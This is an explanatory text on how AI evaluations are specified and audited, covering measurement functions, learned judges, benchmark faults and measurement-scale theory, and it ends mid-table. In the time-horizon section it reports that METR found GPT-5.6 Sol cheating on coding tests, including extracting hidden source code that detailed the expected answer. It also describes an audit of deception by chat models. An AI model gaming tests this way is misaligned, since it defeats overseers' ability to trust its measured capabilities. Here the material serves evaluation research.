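# Specifying and auditing what an AI evaluation measures when its features are learned

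## The parts of an AI evaluation and where learned features enter

An AI evaluation is a procedure that turns an AI system's behaviour into a score. Developers use evaluations to decide whether to release a model, buyers use them to choose between products, and the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to run them. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, defines evaluation as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and affect society, to inform decisions about their use. The most familiar form is the benchmark, a standard set of tasks used to compare systems.

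When a model answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, readers care about the score mainly as a sign of something more general, such as reasoning ability. Measurement researchers call that general property a construct. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) defines a construct as an abstract concept that evaluators can measure only indirectly, through indicators, and gives "mathematical reasoning" and "trustworthiness" as examples.

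Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a statement about the construct. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result, and an evaluation can be reliable without being valid. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of a 2026 textbook, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, from the same book, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site. The rankings barely change between runs, but the top models are those whose training data included the site, so the benchmark is consistently measuring memorization.

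### Five steps from system to score

Suppose someone wants to know whether a language model's summaries of scientific studies claim more than the studies' evidence supports. The construct is overclaiming, and getting from the model to a score takes five steps.

1. Choose cases. The evaluator picks the studies, x₁ to xₙ.
2. Run the system. The system *a* receives each study under conditions *c* (the prompt, the sampling settings, any tools) and returns a summary, yᵢ = run(a, xᵢ, c).
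3. Extract features. A function φ picks out properties of the study and the summary, zᵢ = φ(xᵢ, yᵢ). One such property might be that a "may" in the study has vanished from the summary.
4. Give a verdict. A rule *g* turns the features into a judgement on the case, vᵢ = g(zᵢ), for instance 1 for overclaiming and 0 otherwise.
5. Aggregate. A rule *A* turns the verdicts into one score, for instance the share of 1s.

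The measurement function is the composition of these steps:

M(a; c) = A( g(φ(x₁, run(a, x₁, c))), …, g(φ(xₙ, run(a, xₙ, c))) )

Changing any part gives a different function, even if the benchmark keeps its name. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into more parts, including the prompt technique, the evaluator and the statistical analysis. It also lists the capability under test as an element. The formula above has no symbol for this capability because it is the construct M should track, not part of M.

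Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) went through all five steps in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. Their cases were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from science and medical journals. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models, the newest from early 2025. People chose the three features: a claim about a whole category with no quantifier ("parental warmth is protective"), a result in the present tense, and a recommendation to act. A text counted as "generalized" if its result claims had at least one of these features.

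For the last step they used more than one rule, and the choice changed the result. One rule subtracts the number of generalized abstracts from the number of generalized summaries. By that rule, Claude 2 showed no overgeneralization across the 200 abstracts when given a plain request for a summary. Another rule compares each summary with its own abstract. By that rule, Claude 2 had broadened 10 and narrowed 13, which offset each other in the subtraction.

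They compared each summary with the original text and did not check whether the evidence supported what the researchers had written. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 already contained a generalized conclusion. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which concerns exaggeration in scientific papers, instead defines a claim as overstated when the paper's evidence does not justify it, and as partially overstated when some components have support and others go too far. The question about overclaiming posed above is also whether the evidence justifies the claim. A faithful summary of an exaggerated abstract would fail that test, even though it would pass a comparison with the original text.

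### A word list and a judge

The simplest scorer for this construct consists of a list of cautious words, such as "may", "might", "could", "suggests" and "appears", and a rule that flags a summary if the study's conclusion contains a listed word and the summary contains none. Readers can inspect both the list and the rule in full.

The word list also fails quickly. One abstract in Peters and Chin-Yee's sample reported that, among patients who had a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, those on aspirin had more symptomatic blood clots within 90 days than those on enoxaparin, another anti-clotting drug. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote in its summary that the study "suggests" enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing such clots after these operations. The summary omits the 90-day window and the osteoarthritis, and turns the result of one trial into a general statement about two drugs.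 The word list doesn't flag the summary because it added a cautious word and removed none, but anyone who reads the rule can see why it fails here.

Adding words to a word list can help much less on new examples than on the ones that prompted the additions. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes a checker for a related problem, AI-written memories that drop the hedges and attributions of the conversation they came from. English has only a few ways to say "not", and the checker's word list for negation found 94% of the annotated cases in text it had not been tuned on. There is no fixed set of ways to sound unsure, and the lists for hedging and attribution did worse on new text. Adding forty terms to them raised the share of cases found from 25% to 92% on the examples that had prompted the additions, but the same terms found only 14% on a set written afterwards.

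An evaluator can instead use a judge, a language model prompted to score or compare outputs under a criterion. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) includes a complete judge prompt. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert reviewer, gives it two abstracts of the same paper and asks which makes the "stronger, more sensationalized, and over-hyped claim". The model returns its choice and reasoning.

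The judge combines φ and *g* in one network. Its prompt contains a criterion but no features, whereas the word-list rule contains every feature it uses. A verdict might depend on causal verbs, a missing sample size or the length of the abstract, and reading the prompt cannot show which. The judge's written reasoning does not settle the question either, because it is another output of the same network and may omit whatever influenced the verdict.

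Another limit is visible in the prompt, which includes neither the study's methods nor its results. The judge can still rank the two abstracts by how much they claim, because both describe the same work, but it cannot establish that either claims more than the study supports.

In Kwon's tests, whether a model scored better than a word list or a set of rules depended on the material. On 200 sentences annotated by experts, a model that answered only whether a sentence hedges found 79% of the hedged ones, while the word list found 62%, with about equally few false alarms. On deliberately awkward phrasings, a judge that compared source and memory directly caught 92% of the bad memories, and Kwon's rule-based checker caught 58%. On real memories, the checker caught 95% but raised more false alarms, while the judge caught 30% or 50%, depending on the model behind it. Kwon was testing his own tool,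 the last two comparisons rest on only 46 and 44 memories, and memories are not study summaries. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the learned scorer is better.

### Where learned features enter

A learned feature is one that a model's training determined and no person wrote down. Such features enter evaluations in four places.

Embeddings belong to the feature step. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text or an image. Training adjusts the network so that inputs treated as similar during training get nearby lists. An evaluator could embed a study and its summary and use the distance between them as a sign that the summary has drifted from the study, without anyone having decided what any of the numbers represents.

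Learned scorers produce the verdict and usually also determine the features it is based on. The two kinds are judges and reward models. A reward model is a network that developers train on people's preferences between outputs so that it can give any output a single number. Carro and colleagues note that an evaluation needs a human or AI evaluator when its criteria have no mathematical definition and its dataset has no prior annotation. Open-ended tasks such as summarising often meet both conditions.

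Internal readings come from a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from the activations, such as whether the text is hedged. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that rewrites activations using a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then try to work out what each direction responds to. Burden and colleagues leave research on inner workings out of their definition of evaluation, but this research becomes relevant when somebody uses a reading to score a system or to check a score.

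In the last step, an analyst can fit a scale instead of averaging. Stanford AIMS Lab describes every evaluation as producing a table with systems as rows, items as columns and results in the cells. The analyst fits a statistical model to the whole table. The simplest, the Rasch model, gives system *i* an ability θᵢ and item *j* a difficulty βⱼ, and sets the probability of success at σ(θᵢ − βⱼ), where σ is a curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting finds the abilities and difficulties that best account for the table. Truong and Koyejo's *AI Measurement Science* covers this model and Bradley–Terry models, which build a scale from pairwise comparisons. The analyst chooses to call θ "ability", but if success in the table comes mostly from having memorized the items, θ measures memorization.

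### Hand-written features can mis-measure too

Human-designed features are not necessarily safe either. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and edits the code, and it succeeds if the edited code passes every test in a set the model never sees. The tests are ordinary code that came with the fix made by the project's own programmers.

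OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) audits the set, which the company itself had released. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found material faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and enforced implementation details that a correct solution did not need. For example, the tests for a problem from the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. A problem from the algebra library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests check the repair of three.

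The 138 problems were ones that a strong model had trouble solving, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the full set. Still, at least about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty.

Faults of this kind also change what a pass means. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's later history, so the problem tested memory instead of programming. OpenAI's engineers could trace the fault to particular lines in a file, but nobody can trace a judge's faults that way. Even so, three experts had checked each problem before the set came out in 2024 and missed the faults.

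### Running conditions are part of the function

People can easily leave out the conditions *c* when they quote a score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. A model plays them through a harness, the software that passes it each state of the game, sends its moves back to the game and determines what carries over between turns. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, reports the model's results under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and its best score was 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, its best score was 99.9%.

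Those two figures also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. At "max" effort, the scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness. At "high" effort, they were 54.8% and 99.9%, so the harness accounts for most of the gap. The harness also changes how much reasoning effort matters. Across six effort levels, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with Standard, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with Provider Adapter.

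ARC Prize regards the harnesses as tests of separate questions, one about how models compare through the same minimal interface and one about how well a model does with the tools its provider designed for it. Both questions are reasonable, but people mixed up the answers. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which also appeared in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the setup mattered for the earlier model; the settings were retained reasoning and the condensing of long conversations.

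Overclaiming is just as sensitive to test conditions. Peters and Chin-Yee found that lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled those odds. Carro and colleagues classify temperature as part of the "operational context", along with the tools a system may use and its budget of tokens or queries, and prompt techniques as part of the system's inputs. A report of how often a model overclaims needs to state both the prompt and the temperature.

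## Writing down what an evaluation measures

A specification is a written statement of what an evaluation measures, on which cases, by what rule and in support of what claim. It should include the prompt, the temperature and the decisions evaluators make before they run anything, starting with what they will count as overclaiming.

### From a broad idea to a number

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things like ideology and democracy, which people understand in different ways. In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published a framework for this work, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted it to generative AI. It has four levels:

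1. The background concept is everything people mean by a term.
2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, including the observable signs that evaluators will look for.
3. The measurement instruments are the procedures that produce numbers, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules.
4. The measurements are the numbers themselves.

Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". To systematize it, researchers might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and list patterns that linguists have tied to demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs in an output is an indicator, and the sum of the indicators is the amount of demeaning text in that output. The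 researchers then build an instrument by deciding who will count the patterns and writing guidelines for them. They apply it to a set of outputs and check whether the resulting numbers measure demeaning text as intended, and they may return to an earlier level depending on what they find.

Keeping the definition separate from the instrument lets more people argue about the definition. Someone with a disability can point out, without reading any code, that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational". A programming error that leaves one indicator out of the sum is a fault in the instrument, and finding it takes different skills.

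Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping whose creators gave only a broad definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype.

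### Amount, concept, instances and population

An evaluator who has defined a concept clearly must still specify the rest of the measurement. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) describe every measurement task as measuring the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. For example, an evaluation could measure the prevalence of stereotyping in a search assistant's responses during typical use in the United States. They argue that evaluators should define the other three elements as carefully as the concept, then choose a procedure for each of the four.

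A later Microsoft paper, described below, renames the elements as the systematized concept, the instance type, the population and the estimand. An estimand is the quantity an analyst wants to know, as distinct from the estimate obtained from a particular sample.

Each element can change the result. A response may seem harmless alone but stereotyping when read with the question that prompted it, so the result can depend on whether an instance includes the question. The population matters even more. Evaluators will greatly overestimate the prevalence of stereotyping in typical use if they take their sample from red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't help anyone decide what is worth measuring, or what decision a result should inform.

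### How much benchmark authors write down

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how far published benchmarks meet this kind of standard. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the claims, and a second reviewer sorted the answers into categories.

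Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. The reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. Of all the papers, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Another 12.3% drew their cases only from datasets that were easy to get. The most common scoring method was exact matching against a known answer, and 17.1% of the papers used a language model as a judge for at least part of the scoring.

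Some of these percentages are more reliable than others. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is easier to tell whether a paper includes a statistical test than whether a definition is contested, which is a matter of judgement. The screening model also made errors, and no reviewer saw the papers it wrongly excluded. On 50 papers that people had labelled, its F1 score, which reflects both wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions, was 84%.

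### Forms for declaring the choices

Two recent proposals would standardize what evaluators report. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) offers a questionnaire of 27 questions, some of them optional, about who made the evaluation and why, what it measures, where its data came from, how scoring works, and what evidence there is that it is reliable and valid. An evaluator who uses a judge should also report the judge model, prompting strategy, temperature, and how far the judge agrees with other judges or with people.

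The form's designers filled it in for three well-known benchmarks. One was MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 compares two models' answers in short conversations. The completed form lists GPT-4's agreement with human preferences as 80% and its agreement with another judge, Claude 2, as 75%. It identifies the judge only as "GPT-4". Even the designers left out the version and temperature, which someone would need to run the same judge again.

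In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that covers more than the questionnaire, including plans registered in advance, trial runs, run logs and later maintenance of the benchmark. They doubt that evaluators will fill in more forms, so their software collects what people have already published and marks what is missing. It also replaces a bare benchmark name with a path to the exact subset and metric, because "0.994 on MATH" could refer to several different measurements.

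They applied the software to about 102,000 published results. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the run, usually the temperature or the maximum output length. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled. Some of the missing documentation may be due to the collection process, since only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching entry in the database that supplies their descriptions.

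The test for repeatability is too lenient for evaluations with learned scorers. Reuel and colleagues show a judge's settings to researchers, but the minimum list of settings for repeating a run omits the judge. A result could therefore pass the test even if no outsider knew which model scored it.

### A specification for overclaiming

A short specification for the overclaiming evaluation could read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

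| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended claim | How often model *a* overclaims when someone asks it for a short summary of a clinical study. No claim about other fields. |
| Systematized concept | A summary overclaims if any statement about the results goes beyond what the article's methods and results support: a wider group of patients, a missing time limit, a cause in place of an association, lost uncertainty, or an unsupported recommendation. Repeating an exaggeration from the abstract counts. |
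| Instance type | One full article with one summary of it. |
| Population | Model *a*'s summaries of clinical studies published in English in 2026. |
| Cases | 300 articles drawn at random from a named database, with the list saved. |
| Running conditions | Exact model version and prompt, temperature 0.7, no tools, one summary per article. |
| Estimand | The share of summaries in the population that overclaim. |
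| Scorer | A judge of a stated version at temperature 0, which receives the article, the summary and the definition above. |
| Exceptions | Leave out refusals and summaries that state no result, and report their number separately. |
| Known-answer items | 40 summaries on which three specialists agreed, half of them overclaiming. The judge must get at least 38 right before its verdicts count. |

The entries correspond to parts of the measurement function M. The cases are x₁ to xₙ, the running conditions are *c*, and the scorer implements φ and *g*. The aggregation rule *A* is the share of overclaiming summaries in the sample, which estimates the estimand. Readers may dispute some entries. For example, a reader who thinks it unfair to blame a model for repeating what the researchers wrote in their abstract can now object to the specific sentence that sets this rule.

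The line on exceptions can determine the result. Under this rule, a model that refused to summarize any weakly supported study would lower its overclaiming rate, and only the separate count of refusals would show why.

### One scoring rule and three time horizons

In June 2026, a rule for exceptions changed a prominent measurement more than twentyfold. METR (2026), which tests the capabilities of AI models, was evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. It reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

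METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports the time horizon under three rules for scoring runs in which the model cheated. METR's standard rule counts these runs as failures, which gave about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed the data for several of the long tasks.

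These are estimates of different quantities. The 11.3-hour figure describes the length of task the model completes without cheating. It may understate the model's ability, since the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks on which it cheated. The figure above 270 hours describes the length of task the model can get scored as a success by any means, including cheating. The 71-hour figure describes only the runs in which METR detected no cheating. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. METR states its rule for handling cheating, but a reader who sees "11.3 hours" without that rule can't tell which quantity was estimated.

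### Running an audit from a specification

Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, describe software from Microsoft that carries out an audit from a written specification. The pipeline has six stages:

1. Researchers describe a behaviour and an application in plain language. A language model drafts a systematized concept, with a list of observable patterns marked as acceptable or problematic, and the researchers edit it.
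2. The software turns the patterns into a rubric, a list of criteria that also states how much evidence the judge needs before it marks a violation.
3. The researchers choose which behaviours and conditions to combine, and a language model writes test cases for each combination.
4. Another language model plays the user and converses with the system under audit.
5. A judge decides which criteria apply to each transcript and whether the system complied with each.
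6. A transcript passes only if it complies with every criterion that applies. The output is the reported rate, the share of transcripts that pass.

One file records the settings and the model used at each stage. The software also saves each stage's output, so researchers can repeat the judging without generating new conversations.

Fogliato and colleagues tested the pipeline on deception in conversation. They left intent out of their definition because a transcript does not reveal it. Instead, a system deceives if it makes a claim that matters to the user and contradicts or goes beyond the facts supplied for the scenario. An honest mistake can therefore count as deception, which someone who saw only the label would probably not expect.

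The audited system was GPT-5.5. Six behaviours, four conditions and five scenarios for each combination gave 120 conversations, with Grok 4.3 as the user and GPT-5.5 also as the judge. The reported rate was 82%. The researchers then changed one part at a time:

- Judging the same transcripts five more times gave 81% to 83%.
- Generating the conversations again three times gave 82% to 87%.
- Replacing the simulated user with GPT-5.5 gave more than 90%.
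- Demanding more or less evidence before the judge marked a violation moved the rate from about 80% to more than 90%.
- Replacing the judge moved it from 80% to 95%.

With 120 conversations, chance alone could move a rate of 82% by about six points either way. The effect of the simulated user is therefore less certain than the effect of the judge, since all three judges scored the same transcripts.

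The choice of judge also changed which system looked best. Fogliato and colleagues audited three systems and had the same three models judge all the transcripts. The table gives the reported rates in percent.

| Judge | Rate for GPT-5.5 | Rate for Opus 4.7 | Rate for Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first when it is the judge and last when Grok 4.3 is. The size of the effect depends on the concept being measured. In a similar audit of whether systems infer sensitive attributes about people, none of the changes the researchers compared moved the overall rate by more than about six points. In an audit of responses to people in crisis, changing how the behaviour was elicited had the largest effect, moving the rate by more than 30 points.

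If a transcript must satisfy every applicable criterion to pass, splitting a rubric into finer criteria can lower the reported pass rate even when the system stays the same. Suppose a judge wrongly marks a violation on each criterion with probability α, independently each time. If *k* criteria apply, a faultless transcript fails with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. With α at 1%, that is about 5% for five criteria and 10% for ten.

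### The criterion and the scorer's behaviour

Unlike a word list's verdict, a judge's verdict on a case also depends on training:

vᵢ = J(k, xᵢ, yᵢ; w)

where *k* is now the criterion and *w* stands for the judge's weights, the numbers that training produced. The evaluator can print *k* and identify *w* by a version name, but neither reveals where the judge will draw the line.

Fogliato and colleagues' results show that this gap can be wide even with a detailed rubric. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 judged GPT-5.5's transcripts, their pass rates were nearly the same, at 82% and 80%. Yet they disagreed on 26 of the 120 transcripts and agreed on only 10 failures. Opus 4.7 more often flagged mild concessions under pressure from the user, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors.

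When both judges failed the same transcript, they mostly cited the same criteria. This suggests that they understood the categories similarly but differed over how bad a case must be to count. Fogliato and colleagues expect that a more prescriptive rubric would bring the judges closer, though their agreement would then reflect the choices built into that rubric. (The section on language models and reward models as scorers covers rubric wording.) The comparison is between the judges, so it cannot show which one was right.

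### What a specification can still fix

An evaluator who cannot describe a judge's behaviour can at least keep the judge constant by recording its exact version, prompt and settings, and saving every output and verdict. If a provider withdraws the judge, the evaluator can run its replacement on the saved summaries. Any change in the scores comes from the judge, because the summaries are the same.

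Saving the test cases serves a similar purpose, because if the evaluator draws new articles for every model, some of the difference between two models' results will come from the articles. Conversations are harder to hold constant, since a simulated user reacts to what the system says. In the deception audit, generating new conversations changed the rate more than judging the old ones again did.

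Known-answer items test the judge's behaviour directly. In the overclaiming specification, one item could be the summary that turned a single trial of aspirin and enoxaparin into a general statement about the two drugs. The evaluator repeats the test whenever the judge or its prompt changes. A small set gives limited assurance, because a judge that gets all 40 items right could still be wrong on about 7% of similar cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. The items also provide little evidence about kinds of overclaiming that the specialists did not think to include.

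The intended claim limits what anyone may conclude from an evaluation. Fogliato and colleagues stress that their rates describe only the conversations their design generates. Adding conversations makes the estimates of those rates more precise, but an evaluator needs a separate argument to apply them to real users. Fogliato and colleagues also advise against treating a gap between two systems as decisive if it is smaller than the shift caused by a reasonable change of judge. An evaluator can write such a condition into the specification before seeing any scores. For instance, the specification could allow the conclusion that one model overclaims less than another only if two additional judges, named in advance, rank the models in the same order.

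## Formal definitions of a measurement function

A specification can support the conclusion that one model overclaims less than another without supporting any conclusion about how much less. The representational theory of measurement states what must be true before numbers can support either conclusion. Its standard statement is *Foundations of Measurement* (first volume, 1971), by David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky. The formula for M shows how to compute a score but leaves out the facts about the systems that the score is supposed to preserve, and the representational theory deals with those facts.

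### An order among systems and an order among numbers

The theory starts from an empirical relational structure, a set of objects with observable relations among them. For example, people can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, or end to end to make a longer one. A numerical relational structure is a set of numbers with relations such as ≥ and operations such as addition. A measurement scale is a homomorphism, a mapping *f* from the objects to the numbers that preserves the observed relations. Several objects may share a number, as two rods of equal length do.

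Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, give the condition for preserving an order:

f(a) ≥ f(b) if and only if a ≿ b

A measurement function f assigns numbers to objects so that f(a) ≥ f(b) if and only if a ≿ b, where a ≿ b means that *a* is observed to have at least as much of the attribute as *b*. The observed relation has to be transitive (if a ≿ b and b ≿ c, then a ≿ c) and connected (for any two objects, at least one of a ≿ b and b ≿ a holds). For the length of rods, f also satisfies f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b), where ∘ means laying end to end. There is no obvious way to join two language models so that their tendencies to overclaim add up, so an evaluator has to start from the order ≿.

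Suppose specialists compare summaries by systems A, B and C and find that A overclaims more than B, B more than C, and A more than C. A measurement function f that assigns the systems 3, 2 and 1 preserves this order, and so does one that assigns 90, 12 and 11. One that assigns 3, 1 and 2 doesn't, because it puts C above B. If the specialists had instead found that C overclaims more than A, no function would work, since f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A) makes f(A) greater than itself. An evaluator could still compute a score for each system, but the scores wouldn't show that the specialists' comparisons were circular.

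Missing comparisons can also rule out a numerical representation. In Microsoft's deception audit, three judges each scored three systems. Suppose an evaluator ranks one system above another only if all three judges score it higher. Opus 4.7 then ranks above Grok 4.3, although by only two points when Grok 4.3 is the judge. GPT-5.5 is not ranked against either, because the judges' scores conflict. The relation is therefore not connected, and giving each system a single number cannot represent it. Ranking by the majority of judges gives a full order here (Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3), but majorities can also produce cycles.

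When the observations form an order, many sets of numbers represent it equally well. Luce and Narens (1981) explain that a strictly increasing function turns any one of these sets into any other. For example, 3, 2, 1 and 90, 12, 11 represent the same order, so the size of the gaps between the numbers means nothing.

### Scale types and the statements that survive them

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing what they represent. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, explain that a statement is meaningful if none of these permitted changes can alter whether it is true. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies Stevens' scale types to AI, and the examples in the third column below are Perrier's.

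| Scale | Permitted change | Example | A statement that survives | A statement that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Type of architecture | "A and B have the same architecture." | "A's code number is higher than B's." |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Rank on a leaderboard | "A ranks above B." | "A leads B by more than B leads C." |
| Interval | f becomes af + b, with a > 0 | Ability score from an item-response model | "A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C." | "A is twice as able as B." |
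| Ratio | f becomes af, with a > 0 | Energy used in training | "A used twice as much energy as B." | "A used 5", with no unit. |

The interval row excludes "twice" because the ratio of two values on an interval scale can change when the units change. For example, the ratio of 20 °C to 10 °C is 2, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and their ratio is 1.36.

Renumbering ordinal ratings can change which of two averages is higher, which matters for judges. Luce and Suppes give an example that fits severity ratings. Suppose a judge rates three summaries by one model 1, 4 and 5, and three by another model 2, 3 and 6. The second model has the higher mean, 3.67 against 3.33. If the ratings represent only order, the evaluator may change them to 1, 5, 6 and 2, 2.1, 6.1, which preserves that order. The first model then has the higher mean, 4 against 3.4, but its median is higher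 under both sets of numbers.

Ferrante and colleagues tested how much the spacing of a measure's values matters in the evaluation of search engines. They argue that most of the field's usual measures are not interval scales. They replaced each measure's values with their rank positions, so that neighbouring values were equally far apart, and repeated the statistical tests. On average, this changed 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly. The spacing therefore matters a great deal, but the experiment doesn't establish that equal spacing is right, because it didn't measure whether each step from one value to the next is worth the same amount to a person searching.

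Most of these restrictions don't apply to counts. If one model overclaims in 60 of 300 summaries and another in 30, the first overclaimed twice as often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* calls such scales absolute, because nothing about the numbers is open to choice. The restrictions apply again when someone treats a count as an amount of something else, such as reading overclaims as an amount of carelessness with evidence, or correct answers as an amount of reasoning ability. Luce and Suppes leave ability testing out of their subject, noting that testers count correct answers but nobody has supplied axioms for the attribute the count is supposed to measure.

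### Perrier's programme for AI

Perrier proposes a general measurement theory for AI that would combine the representational theory with measure theory (the mathematics underlying probability), the science of physical measurement, and psychological testing. The proposal divides an AI system into five layers, each with its own observables:

- The physical layer includes voltage and power supply.
- The systems layer includes response times and the scheduling of resources.
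- The model layer includes a network's weights.
- The task layer includes answers, labels and actions.
- The contextual layer includes cooperation between systems and alignment with human values.

Some observables are direct, such as energy use or the value of a weight, and an engineer can read them off. Others are indirect, such as capability, which researchers may infer from success rates. Perrier notes that direct readings often need further interpretation before anyone can learn much about behaviour from them.

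Perrier also suggests that anyone making a measurement claim should declare the empirical system, the numerical system, the mapping between them and the permitted changes of scale. For the overclaiming evaluation, the empirical system could be a set of models ordered by how often specialists find overclaims in their summaries. The numerical system is the numbers from 0 to 1 with the relation ≥, and the mapping is M. No change of scale is allowed if the claim concerns the share of summaries that overclaim, but any strictly increasing function may be allowed if it concerns a broader disposition to exaggerate. The specification in the previous section has no entry for permitted changes of scale, and adding one would let readers check whether "twice as much" is a legitimate conclusion.

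A further suggestion is to define an AI observable as a measurable function:

φ: (Ω, 𝓕) → (ℝ, 𝓑(ℝ))

A measurement function gives a real-number score to each state in Ω, the set of states the system could be in. 𝓕 lists the groups of states that measurement can tell apart, and 𝓑(ℝ) contains the intervals of real numbers and the sets built from them. For every set of scores in 𝓑(ℝ), the states that produce those scores must form a group in 𝓕, so two states that no measurement can distinguish must get the same score. Perrier hopes that this requirement will expose vague notions such as "understanding", because researchers would have to turn them into a function before comparing systems. But the requirement rules out very little. A summary's letter count and a specialist's verdict both satisfy it, and the letter count would still satisfy it if an evaluator labelled it "overclaiming".

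The paper is an outline, with a fuller treatment to follow, and proves no theorem about AI systems. Under the classical theorems it draws on, a scale of a certain type exists if a relation satisfies certain axioms. Perrier does not show that the relation "at least as capable as" satisfies these axioms, and lists incomplete and circular orderings among the obstacles.

### An audit against a declared meaning

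In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) use a formal scheme to produce numerical results. A grounding claim is a claim that a system's symbols are about something, as the word "cat" is about cats. They first posted the framework in December 2025 and revised it in October 2026.

They keep the system's own workings apart from the auditor's standard. On the system's side, an encoder Φ turns an expression σ into an internal state, and a readout 𝒜 turns that state into a meaning, so the system's interpretation is g(σ) = 𝒜(Φ(σ)). On the auditor's side is a target meaning, I(σ). The error on one expression is the distance between the two:

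ε(σ) = d(g(σ), I(σ))

Their small example is an agent that learned by trial and error to move around a 10-by-10-unit plane. It obeys commands made of a colour and a direction, such as RED WEST, which means "go to the point one unit west of the red landmark". The auditor declares the following.

| Declaration | In plain words | In this case |
|---|---|---|
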